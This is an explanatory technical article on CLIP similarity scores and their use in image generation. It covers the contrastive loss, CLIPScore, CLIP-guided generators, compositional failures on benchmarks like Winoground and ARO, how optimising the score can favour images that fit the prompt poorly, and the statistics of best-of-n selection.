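# CLIP similarity as an objective for image generation, and how it can be gamed

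## What CLIP is and how it came to steer image generators

The software company Roboflow (2021) and a partner built a browser game that gave players a silly prompt, such as "a giraffe in the arctic", and ranked their drawings by how well they matched it. Players found that they could rank relatively high by writing the prompt on the canvas instead of drawing it.

The scorer in the game was CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and the closeness of the two lists is a score for how well the picture and text match. Almost immediately, people began using this score to steer image generators, searching for the pictures that scored highest against a prompt. This worked well enough to set off a wave of text-to-image art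 in 2021, and researchers still use CLIP to choose among generated images. Relying on the score can also go wrong much as the drawing game did, because a picture can score high without fitting the prompt.

### Two encoders and one shared space

An encoder is a network that reduces its input to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version whose image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. It passes the patches through a twelve-layer transformer, the type of network that language models also use. A second twelve-layer transformer reads the text. Each encoder outputs 512 numbers. No one assigned meanings to the 512 positions, and image vectors become comparable with text vectors only through training.

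Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described CLIP's training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web, using 500,000 search queries and taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. Given an image, the model had to pick the text that belonged to it out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets, according to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement. Training used a contrastive loss, which adjusted the image and text encoders so that the vectors of true pairs moved closer together and those of mismatched pairs moved apart. The texts were whatever people had put beside the images online, and no one rated how well each text described its image.

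"Close" here refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector **v** and a text vector **c**,

cos(**v**, **c**) = (**v** · **c**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**c**‖),

that is, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. Suppose that the vectors had two entries instead of 512, and that the text "a red bicycle" had the vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A photograph of a red bicycle might have the vector (8, 6), with length 10. The products add up to 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48, and the cosine is 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A photograph of a bowl of soup might have the vector (4, −3). Its products with the text vector add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors stand at a right angle. Doubling every entry of a vector would change neither result, since only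 direction counts.

The CLIP score of an image and a text is this cosine. In theory it can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but actual scores fall in a much smaller range. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative score, and theirs were generally between roughly 0 and 0.4. Roboflow mostly saw scores between 0.15 and 0.40, and a demonstration version of its game rescaled that range to 0–100 so that players could see a difference. A cosine of 0.3, which would be a poor match in the bicycle example, may therefore be a good one in practice.

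CLIPScore, written as one word, is the metric that Hessel and colleagues published:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0).

The formula sets negative cosines to zero and rescales positive ones to roughly the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, so 0.30 becomes 0.75. Other researchers multiply the cosine by 100, so the same pair scores 30. Readers comparing figures across papers therefore have to check both the scale and the version of CLIP.

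Hessel and colleagues made CLIPScore to judge how well machine-written captions fit existing photographs. Older metrics compare a caption with captions that people wrote for the same photograph, while CLIPScore needs only the photograph and the caption being judged. In one test, the team used 250 of its own pictures that had never been on the internet, so CLIP could not have memorised them, and obtained two machine-written captions for each. Three of the researchers then picked the more accurate caption. CLIPScore agreed with the majority in 86% of cases, against 93% agreement among the researchers. This is good evidence that CLIPScore works for literal captions of ordinary photographs when nobody has tuned the captioning programs to raise it. In image generation, the text stays fixed and the picture varies instead.

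### From choosing pictures to making them

Two kinds of image generator are relevant here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two are trained against each other. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to images. It can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps.

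OpenAI first used CLIP in image generation with DALL-E, a text-to-image model of neither kind, also from January 2021. DALL-E built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Aditya Ramesh and colleagues had it produce 512 candidates for a caption and kept those with the best CLIP scores. Two standard automatic measures of image quality improved as the number of candidates grew to 32, with diminishing returns beyond that.

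OpenAI published CLIP's weights, the numbers that make up the trained networks, but withheld DALL-E's, so outsiders tried to get the same result by combining CLIP with existing generators. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a chronicle of the scene, the weights came out on 5 January 2021 and people worked out within a day that CLIP could guide such generators. A couple of weeks later Ryan Murdock, then a student of cognitive neuroscience, released The Big Sleep. It joined CLIP to BigGAN, a GAN from Google that had not been trained on sentences, and searched BigGAN's latent vectors for one whose image scored highly against the prompt. In February, *Generating images from caption and vice versa* (Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini, 2021) used a genetic algorithm for the search, breeding candidates over 500 generations. By June, *CLIP-Guided GAN Image Generation* (Smith and Colton, 2021) had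 compared four such tools for use by artists.

Around the beginning of April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson replaced BigGAN with a newer model, VQGAN, and the combination became one of the standard ways of making AI art that year. For *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), Crowson, Biderman and colleagues later asked people to rate the method's pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt. Raters were told to score a good-looking picture that missed the prompt below a rougher one that matched it. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 over twelve prompts. The best of three publicly available rivals averaged 3.3, even though the team had picked the best of five images for each rival and hadn't done so for its own method. The team also chose the prompts, and OpenAI had refused it access to the full-size models, so the margin may overstate the method's advantage. But because the ratings came from people rather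 than CLIP, they are still evidence that raising the CLIP score could produce pictures that people thought matched the prompt.

Users also learned to adjust their prompts. Someone noticed that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a video-game engine, made the pictures look more realistic. ML Berkeley suggests that CLIP's training data probably contained many polished game images with that phrase in the caption.

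Crowson applied the idea to diffusion models in 2021, in a method that became known as CLIP-guided diffusion. At each denoising step, the program nudges the unfinished picture towards a higher CLIP score. One hobbyist, chrissarmstrong (2021), still did much of the selecting himself or herself, letting a home computer produce 50 or 100 pictures from a prompt overnight and keeping the 5 to 10% that looked best. In December, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) took up the technique in *GLIDE*. They trained special versions of CLIP on noisy images, because the half-finished pictures in a diffusion run look unlike the ones the public CLIP had learned from.

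CLIP similarity has also been used in training. Kim and Ye (2021) fine-tuned a diffusion model with a CLIP objective to edit images. Unlike guidance, which alters one image at a time, fine-tuning changes the generator and so affects every image it makes afterwards. Hessel and colleagues similarly proposed CLIPScore as a reward for training captioning models.

From 2022, the best-known generators used CLIP as an input rather than an objective. *MindDiffuser* (2023), a paper on reconstructing images from brain activity, distinguishes the two uses. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion take CLIP's vectors as a description of what to draw and produce the picture in a forward pass through the model. The Big Sleep and similar programs keep changing the picture to raise its CLIP score. Someone who types a prompt into Stable Diffusion is using CLIP, but the ordinary process doesn't search for a high CLIP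 score.

Researchers continued to use image-text scorers to choose among generated images after the early art tools fell out of use. Google's Parti model, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), generated 16 images per prompt and ranked them with a scorer other than CLIP. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) compared CLIPScore with a newer scorer for choosing among DALL-E 3 images. As recently as July 2026, *Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* used CLIP and a second image model to pick from sets of four candidates. Researchers have also long reported CLIP scores in evaluations as routine evidence that one generator follows prompts better than another.

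### Measuring pictures and deciding which ones exist

The target is what the user wants, which is an image that people judge to match the prompt. No formula for that exists, and asking people about every candidate would be slow and expensive, so practitioners optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The CLIP score is such a proxy. Gaming means raising the proxy by means that do not serve the target. Some players of the drawing game did this knowingly, but gaming does not require intention. A search procedure that compares only scores will keep a written-out prompt over a good drawing if the written-out prompt scores higher. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes the objective.

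OpenAI made a related comparison about image classifiers, not generators, when it announced CLIP. It wrote that a model that does well on a benchmark and poorly elsewhere is like a student who passed an exam by studying only past years' questions. OpenAI tested this on CLIP by using its features to fit a simple classifier to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ImageNet test rose by almost 10%, but average performance on seven other test sets did not improve.

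How much harm a proxy's errors do depends on how people use it. If a researcher only scores finished images and reports the average, some images will score too high and others too low, but the score has no influence on the images themselves. If the researcher uses the score to choose which images to keep, overrated images are more likely to survive. The winner among 512 candidates may have won because it fits the prompt or because CLIP overrates it, and a larger pool offers more chances of a large overrating. A program that alters the image itself over hundreds of steps to raise the score can create such errors without relying on chance.

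GLIDE (Nichol and colleagues) compared two ways of steering a diffusion model toward a prompt. CLIP guidance uses CLIP as an outside scorer, while classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's effect on the diffusion model's own predictions. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much higher, but the team suspected that it was finding images that scored well without matching the prompt better. They had people compare pairs of images, with each method set to the strength that judges had preferred in an earlier round. The judges preferred classifier-free guidance, which earned an Elo score of 110.9 for matching the caption, against 29.3 for CLIP guidance. That gap corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons, and the gap for realism corresponds to about 71%.

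The experiment used different CLIP models to steer the images and to score them, but the two were closely related, and separating them was not enough to make the measurement reliable. CLIP guidance did improve how well images matched the caption, since images made with no guidance scored only −106.2 on that measure, but the CLIP score overstated the improvement. The ranking of the two methods also does not hold everywhere. When Crowson and colleagues tested small public versions of GLIDE on their twelve prompts, raters gave the CLIP-guided one 3.3 and the classifier-free one 2.3.

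CLIP scores are still used both to guide image generation and to evaluate the results, sometimes in the same paper. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) steered a diffusion model with CLIP, changed the schedule that sets how strongly the guidance acts at each step, and cited the resulting higher CLIP scores as evidence of better image quality. Those scores show that the new schedule is better at raising CLIP scores, but assessing image quality calls for a measure that wasn't used to generate the images.

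## What the similarity score measures and what it leaves out

The CLIP score is a by-product of training CLIP to match texts with pictures, so what a high score indicates depends on the loss that this training minimizes.

### The contrastive loss

The pseudocode in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* starts from a batch of N image-text pairs. The program computes the cosine of every image with every text, which gives a table of N rows and N columns with the true pairs on the diagonal. It then multiplies each cosine by a scale. Training adjusts the scale along with the networks, and OpenAI capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. With the scale at its cap, the entry for image i and text j is

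zᵢⱼ = 100 × cos(**v**ᵢ, **c**ⱼ).

To turn a row into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total. The loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that its own text receives, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program does the same down the columns, where the task is to find the right image for each text, and averages the results:

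L = (1 / 2N) Σᵢ [ −ln( exp(zᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ) ) − ln( exp(zᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼᵢ) ) ].

The loss is called symmetric because it treats the two directions alike. Suppose that a batch has only three pairs, with these cosines:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Photograph of the bicycle | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Photograph of the soup | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

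The scaled entries for the dog photograph are 30, 28 and 27. Its own caption gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.84, for a loss of 0.17. The bicycle photograph has the same gaps between entries, so its loss is the same. The soup photograph's caption gets only 0.67, for a loss of 0.41, and the average loss over the three rows is 0.25. Down the columns, the right images get probabilities of 0.91, 0.71 and 0.67, for an average loss of 0.28. The batch loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.27. Random guessing would give a loss of ln 3, or 1.10.

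The bicycle caption has a fairly large loss because the dog photograph scores 0.28 against it, just 0.01 below the bicycle photograph. The next training step would push that wrong pair apart. It would not need to bring any true pair close to a cosine of 1, because the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Adding 0.5 to all nine cosines would leave every probability unchanged. The wrong answers also come only from the batch, and nothing in this batch forces the model to distinguish "a dog on a beach" from "a beach on a dog".

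### What an ideal model would score

For an image x, the batch holds one text that came with x, drawn from p(y | x), and N − 1 texts drawn from the general pool, with distribution p(y). If text k is the true one, the probability of seeing this set of texts is p(yₖ | x) times the product of p(yⱼ) for all the others. Dividing by the product of p(yⱼ) over all N texts, which is the same for every k, leaves p(yₖ | x) / p(yₖ). If a model had unlimited training data and could give any score to any pair, its best guess would therefore give each text a probability proportional to that ratio.

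The model's own guess is in proportion to exp(z), so the two agree when exp(z) is proportional to the ratio. Since p(y | x) equals p(x, y) / p(x), this means

z(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] + constant.

The image-to-text task alone would allow a different constant for each image, and the text-to-image task a different one for each text. Only a single constant satisfies both. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often an image and a text occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) start their analysis of CLIP from this result in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

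In image generation, the prompt is fixed and the pictures vary. The formula then splits into ln p(y | x), which depends on the picture, and −ln p(y), which is the same for every candidate. The ideal score therefore ranks pictures by how likely people on the web would be to put the prompt's text beside each one.

This is a different quantity from how likely the picture is, given the caption. By Bayes' rule,

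ln p(x | y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] + ln p(x),

and the last term, which measures how common such a picture is at all, is missing from the score. Compare an ordinary photograph of a dog on a beach with a picture that crams in five dogs, a parasol, a lighthouse and the sea. If the crammed picture is twice as likely to carry the caption, its scaled score is higher by ln 2 = 0.69, which is 0.007 in the raw cosine. Suppose also that pictures like it are a million times rarer. Someone who wanted a typical picture for the caption should count that as a penalty of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, but the score has no term for it. Even a perfectly trained CLIP would have no term for realism.

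The formula also applies only to images that occur in the training data. For a picture unlike anything on the web, p(x) is practically zero, so the ratio has no useful value. The network still outputs a number for such a picture, but training never corrected it.

CLIP falls short of the ideal partly because of how few numbers each of its vectors contains. This limits the rank of the table of cosines for a large set of pairs, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build the table's rows. Uesaka and colleagues show that with vectors of d numbers, the rank cannot exceed d + 1 after allowing for the constant, or 513 for the version of CLIP with 512 numbers per vector. If the ideal table has a higher rank, no choice of vectors reproduces it exactly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) lists the same limit among the main results on CLIP's optimum. Training may also stop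 short of the best solution, and even 400 million pairs cover only a small part of what pictures can show.

To loosen the limit, Uesaka and colleagues replaced each single vector with a set of weighted vectors and trained models on two public collections of image-text pairs. When they fitted simple classifiers to the results, average accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 67.0% to 69.0% with the smaller collection and from 77.9% to 79.1% with the larger. The gains are modest, and the failures described below seem to have more to do with what the loss rewards than with a shortage of dimensions.

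### Reading the scale

Matching pairs can score far below 1, in the range of 0.15 to 0.40 that Roboflow saw, because a true pair only has to score higher than the mismatched pairs in its batch. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* also describes a mathematical result showing that the loss pushes image vectors and text vectors apart as groups, creating a separation that researchers call the modality gap.

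Because the scores fall in a narrow range, small differences can matter a great deal. In classification, CLIP multiplies the cosine by 100 before converting it to a probability. If one caption scores 0.30 and another 0.25, the scaled gap is 5, and the odds in favour of the first are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by only 2.5, so the same gap becomes 0.125.

| Gap in raw cosine | Gap in CLIPScore | Odds ratio in classification |
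|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 148 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | about 22,000 |

If a new generator raises the average CLIPScore from 0.75 to 0.76, the cosine similarity has risen by 0.004, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. The odds are for CLIP's training task of matching texts to the images they came with, not for whether a picture is correct. Anything that makes the text more likely to accompany the picture raises the score, even if the user wouldn't call it a better match, so whether the gain matters depends on what caused it.

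### Why matching rarely requires composition

The prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere" has the same seven words as "a blue cube on a red sphere", which swaps the colours, and "a blue sphere on a red cube", which swaps the positions. Linking each colour to the right object is called attribute binding, and the objects' positions relative to each other are spatial relations.

An ideal score would separate the three texts, because few people would put the first one beside a picture of the second. But the training task hardly ever requires this. When a batch of 32,768 includes a picture of a red cube on a blue sphere, the other texts are about other things, so a model that detects only red, blue, a cube and a sphere will find the right text. Likewise, it can match "three dogs on a sofa" without counting unless the batch also contains "two dogs on a sofa". Negation is rarer still, since people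 seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't show. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this scarcity as one reason CLIP produces nearly the same vector for "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much the loss rewards binding. The proof uses a simplified loss in which each image comes with its own caption and one wrong caption. If a fraction π of the wrong captions are rearrangements of the right one, a model that ignores which colour goes with which object has a loss at most about π × ln 2 higher than a model that gets the pairing right. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a rearrangement, the difference is at most about 0.00007. CLIP's actual loss uses thousands of wrong captions at once, so a rearrangement is more likely to appear, but almost all of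 the wrong captions still differ from the right one in their words.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models need word order or image layout to match captions to images. A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. The researchers measured matching accuracy on two standard collections of captioned photographs, with 5,000 and 1,000 test images, then shuffled the words of every caption and repeated the test. In a separate version, they cut each image into pieces, such as nine equal patches, and rearranged those instead. Most models lost only a little accuracy, so they could do well on the kind of task they had trained on without using order or layout.

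### Tests with rearranged captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that a model cannot pass if it ignores the order of the words in a caption. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Some pairs test counting by swapping the numbers of people and windows in a scene.

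A model gets the text score on an example if, for both images, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one. It gets the image score if, for both captions, the right image scores higher than the wrong one. The group score requires both. For a human comparison, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each image and caption matched.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
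| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The image score is the most relevant to image generation because it holds the text fixed and compares pictures. CLIP scored well below chance on it. CLIP often rated the same picture higher for both captions, which gets no credit, whereas random scores would sometimes get both captions right. A below-chance score therefore doesn't mean that CLIP generally ranked the wrong picture first. On examples whose two photographs came from the same shoot, with similar people and lighting, CLIP's image score was zero. In nearly 90% of all examples, using CLIP to choose between the two pictures would have given the wrong picture for at least one caption.

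Some Winoground items are difficult for other reasons. According to work cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. These items can't account for CLIP's low image score. If all of them were removed, and all of CLIP's successes were among the remaining items, its score would rise only to about 15%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), from annotated photographs. It has 23,937 relation cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" versus "the grass is eating the horse". It also has 28,748 attribution cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" versus "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP picked the right caption in 63% of relation cases and 62% of attribution cases, where chance is 50%. Averaged over types of relation, its accuracy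 was 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

CLIP did better at picking out an original caption from four scrambled versions of it. It was right 46% of the time on one collection and 59% on the other, against 20% for chance, so it does not treat a caption purely as a bag of words. However, Lo notes that many scrambled captions are ungrammatical, and a model can reject those without using the picture.

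### Training on hard negatives

If the training batches contain too few rearranged captions, the obvious remedy is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this by swapping nouns, adjectives or phrases in each caption. They also added images that CLIP already rated as similar to those in the batch. Wrong answers chosen to be difficult are called hard negatives. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes the change to the loss, which adds the swapped captions to the sum in the denominator. This applies only to the image-to-text half, since the swapped captions have no images of their own.

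Suppose the cube's picture scores 0.30 against both the right caption and the colour swap. In an ordinary batch, the loss may be close to zero. With the swap added, the right caption's probability can't exceed one half, and the loss stays at ln 2 = 0.69 or more until training separates the two scores.

The team fine-tuned CLIP this way on a collection of captioned photographs and called the result NegCLIP. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attribution, and on the scrambled captions it rose to 86% and 91%. Standard classification and matching tests showed no substantial loss. These are large gains, but the training captions and the test captions were rearranged in similar ways. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ran both models on a wider set of tests:

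| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding: CLEVR-bind | 22.2% | 21.8% | 25% |
| Binding: Natural Colors | 71.3% | 79.2% | 50% |
| Binding: ARO attribution | 61.3% | 72.4% | 50% |
| Spatial: WhatsUp | 31.9% | 33.2% | 25% |
| Spatial: COCO questions | 47.0% | 46.1% | 50% |
| Spatial: Visual Genome questions | 47.1% | 47.2% | 50% |
| Negation: NegBench, COCO | 39.2% | 31.4% | 25% |
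| Negation: NegBench, VOC | 38.3% | 26.5% | 25% |

NegCLIP improved on two of the three binding tests but not the third. It gained almost nothing on spatial relations and got worse at negation, which its swapped captions had not covered. Other fine-tuned models have had similar problems. A model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned improved from 51% to 57% on short spatial captions but fell from 60% to 50%, which is chance, on longer captions with swapped objects. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that some models fine-tuned on synthetic negated captions then matched texts with unrelated images. Training on hard negatives can teach a model the distinctions they contain, but so far the gains have not carried over reliably to other forms of composition.

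### Whether the limit lies in the geometry

Kang and colleagues concluded that retraining could not fix the problem. They argue that no space that compares images and texts by the cosine of single vectors can represent basic content together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

A picture of a cube and a sphere should score higher with "cube" and "sphere" than with any absent object. Some researchers argue that the best vector for this picture is the sum of the cube vector and the sphere vector, rescaled to length 1. A red cube should stay closer to other cubes than to other objects, so its vector must be the cube vector plus a small step. It should also be closer to the word "red" than a blue cube is, so the step must point towards "red".

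Suppose a vector has four entries, for cube, sphere, red and blue, and a colour counts half as much as an object. A red cube is (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and a blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 0.5), so a picture of both has the vector (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). A blue cube is (1, 0, 0, 0.5) and a red sphere is (0, 1, 0.5, 0), which add up to the same vector. The two pictures therefore get the same score against any text. A red cube on its own has a cosine of only 0.71 with that vector, so a missing sphere would show up clearly, unlike a colour swap.

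For negation, Kang and colleagues require "not a dog" to be less similar to "a dog" than any other text is. They derive from this that the vector for a negated text must point in the opposite direction from the vector for the plain text. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a dog" and "not a cat" would be exactly as similar as "a dog" and "a cat". But the team also requires the negated pair to be more similar than the plain pair, since both negations are true of nearly everything.

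The proof about binding has a weak step, because the requirement was only that present objects score higher than absent ones, and many vectors besides the exact sum satisfy it. Lo restated the conditions for scenes of coloured objects and showed that a suitable space exists. Each picture's vector can be the same as its own caption's, which gives a cosine of 1 with that caption and less with every other. Ranking every present object above every absent one at the same time is harder, but vectors of 512 numbers can do it for scenes of up to 256 objects. Lo's result answers the claim about binding but does not deal with negation or with all of the original conditions.

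In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) showed that training can find such a solution. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, then tested them on scenes containing only objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to reliably identify which properties belonged together. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

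The successful models multiplied properties as well as adding them. In the cube example, a fifth entry could hold the product of colour and shape, with red and cube counted as +1 and blue and sphere as −1. A red cube and a blue sphere each contribute +1 to this entry, while a blue cube and a red sphere each contribute −1, so the two scenes no longer have the same vector.

CLIP behaves much more like the additive case. Uselis and colleagues accounted for up to 84% of the variation in its text vectors, and 71% in its image vectors, by adding separate contributions for each colour, shape and so on. The rest contains information about binding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors alone identified the objects in synthetic scenes with 96% accuracy, and one trained on its text vectors made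 almost no errors. But the two encoders store this information in ways that don't match, so it hardly affects the cosine between an image and a text.

Lo also measured how far apart the text encoders of 18 published models place a caption and its colour swap. For the version of CLIP whose vectors have 512 numbers, the average distance was 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97. A picture's scores for the two captions can differ by at most the distance between them, and they differ by that much only if the picture's vector points exactly along the difference between the caption vectors. NegCLIP had an average distance of 0.320, but its fine-tuning differed in other ways too, so the hard negatives may not account for the whole increase. The claim of impossibility therefore seems too strong for binding, but it fairly describes what CLIP learned, and newer models of the same type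 in Lo's sample do not look very different.

### Agreement with human judges

Human ratings show that the score is dependable for captions of photographs. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with 17,000 ratings in which experts scored, from 1 to 4, how well a caption described a photograph. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put items in the same order and is 100 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. CLIPScore reached 51.2. The best older metric, which also used captions that people had written for the same photographs, reached 50.1.

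A second comparison showed that CLIPScore is excellent at rejecting a caption for the wrong picture but much weaker at ranking captions that are roughly right. It used pairs of captions that people had already judged against each other. When one caption belonged to the photograph and the other was wrong, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time. This fell to 70.4% when both were machine-written captions for the right photograph. When both were correct and written by people, it was 56.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

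That weakness matters for image generation because a good generator usually gets the main content right, so its candidates for one prompt differ mostly in the details. A high correlation over a mix of good and terrible matches is therefore weak evidence that the score will choose well among 16 decent attempts at the same prompt.

How closely the score matches human judgment also depends on the type of prompt. Hessel and colleagues tested simple content by pairing true captions with copies in which one noun had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher in 87% of cases, and people were right about 92% of the time on a slightly different version of the task. The gap is far wider for compositional content, with Winoground image scores of 10.5% for CLIP and 88.5% for people. The binding and spatial results from 2025 suggest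 that this gap has not closed for plain CLIP. Both tests used photographs, though, and generated pictures can contain faults that no photograph has.

Kong and Kwak (2023), in *Analyzing Multimodal Objectives Through the Lens of Generative Diffusion Guidance*, examined pictures made by steering a diffusion model that had no text input of its own, so anything in them that matched the prompt had to come from the guidance. The guiding model was BLIP, which can compute a contrastive score like CLIP's but also has a captioning objective, which estimates how likely a caption is, word by word, given the picture. Contrastive guidance rendered the main object in fine detail but often left out lesser objects or gave a colour to the wrong thing. In a user study, people judged that pictures made with the captioning objective matched the prompts better. The evidence consists mainly of selected examples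 and concerns BLIP, but the errors are those one would expect from the contrastive loss.

These results fit the GLIDE comparison, in which judges preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance. Researchers can use the score to check whether the requested things are roughly present, but it is poor evidence for prompts that depend on how those things are arranged. Researchers have since turned to scorers such as VQAScore, which is computed from a model's answer to a question about the image.

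### Omission and gaming

A generator may produce a blue cube on a red sphere when the user wanted a red cube on a blue sphere. If both pictures score 0.30, the score omits the difference between them. Gaming, by contrast, occurs when a fault in a picture, such as the prompt written across it, raises its score.

Negation can leave part of a prompt out of the score or make the score reward the opposite of what the prompt asks for. If "a street" and "a street with no cars" had exactly the same vector, the score would not reflect the exclusion of cars. But the word "cars" usually pulls the text vector towards pictures of cars, so adding a car raises the score. Kang and colleagues mention search engines built on CLIP that return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". The score also has no term for realism. This is only an omission until an unnatural picture suggests the caption more strongly than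 a natural one and so scores higher, as the crammed beach scene did.

When the score leaves something out, selection can also do worse than a coin toss. Suppose the correct cube picture scores 0.310, and the swapped one scores 0.325 because its shapes are cleaner. Best-of-n selection will keep the swapped picture. The score doesn't reward the swap itself, but it gives the correct colours too little weight to offset the cleaner shapes.

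Choosing from more candidates has no effect on details that don't change the score, but it makes faults that raise the score more likely to appear in the winner. If a generator gets the colours right half the time and the colours don't affect the score, the winner will have the right colours half the time, whether it came from 16 candidates or 512. But if one picture in 100 has a fault that lifts its score above that of every picture without the fault, the chance that a faulty picture wins is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, with 16 candidates, and 99.4% with 512.

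## How generators are optimised for the score

Best-of-n selection can keep faults that a generator already makes, but it can't add new ones. Other ways of raising the CLIP score rewrite the prompt, search over the generator's input, adjust each step of a diffusion run or retrain the generator. Most of these methods can produce pictures that the original generator almost never would. Some of those pictures fit the prompt better than anything in a large random sample, while others score higher without fitting it better.

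### Choosing among finished images

Selection leaves the generator unaltered. The program generates n images from a prompt, scores each one against that prompt and returns the image with the highest score. This image is an ordinary output of the generator, so it looks as natural as the others.

Selection still changes which images come out, and the KL divergence measures by how much. It is the average, over the images that selection returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. Take an image that outscores a share u of everything the generator makes for the prompt. It can turn up in any of the n draws, and it wins if the other n − 1 images all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n among the winners, so

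KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 256 this is 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical winner is about 95 times as likely as it was before.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, although researchers had long treated it as exact. If a generator had two equally likely outputs, selection could at most make the better one certain, so the divergence would never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n became. The formula is close when the generator almost never produces the same output twice, which is usually true for images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to continuous outputs.

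The gain in score from picking the best of n images depends on how the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the best score is about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the average, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

| Candidates | Upper limit on KL divergence | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
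|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.8 |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 2.8 |
| 4,096 | 7.3 nats | 3.6 |

Suppose a prompt's images score 0.28 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 256 images would then score about 0.336, and generating sixteen times as many would raise the best score by only 0.016.

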